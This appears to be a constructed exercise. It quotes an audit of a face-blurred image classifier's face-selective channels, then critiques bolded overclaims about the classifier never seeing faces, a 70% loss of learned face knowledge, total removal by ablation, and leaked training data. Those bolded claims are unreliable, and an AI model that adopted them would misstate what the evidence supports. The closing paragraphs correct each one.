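> The developer states that it blurred every human face in the classifier's 1.2 million training images. The auditor inspected a random sample of 3,000 blurred training images and found no clear face, so at most about 1,200 training images contain one (95% confidence). **The classifier has never seen a human face.**
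>
> The auditor searched all 2,012 convolutional channels, counting each whole channel as one unit. The test set had 10,000 unedited photographs, half of them with faces. The rest included animals, dolls and people with hidden faces. The auditor used half of the photographs to select channels and the other half to confirm them, with a Bonferroni correction for 2,012 tests.
>
> The search confirmed 12 face-selective channels. It found 40 in a network trained in the same way on unblurred images and three in an untrained network. Two retrained copies of the audited classifier had 10 and 15. **Blurring therefore removed 70% of what the classifier would have learned about faces.**
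>
> Full tests had identified 50 face channels in the unblurred network, so the search's recall was 80%. At that recall, the audited classifier has about 15, but the figure could be higher if its face channels are weaker. **Switching off these channels would remove all information about faces.**
>
> The results support a claim of response: some channels respond more strongly to faces than to the other content tested. **The classifier relies on these channels to recognise objects worn on the face. They also show that it has leaked information about people in the training images.**

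With an upper bound of 1,200 images, the auditor can't say "never", but could say that the developer blurred the faces in nearly all the images.

The number of channels fell by 70%, from 40 to 12, but this doesn't measure what the classifier learned, because the 12 channels may together carry much the same information as the 40. To compare how easily the two networks' activations reveal a face, the auditor would need to train the same probe on both.

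The auditor also can't switch off all 15 channels, because the search found only 12 of them. Even with all 15 switched off, new probes might still read faces from the remaining channels.

The claim that the classifier relies on its face channels needs an ablation, and the claim about leaked information needs a test such as membership inference.
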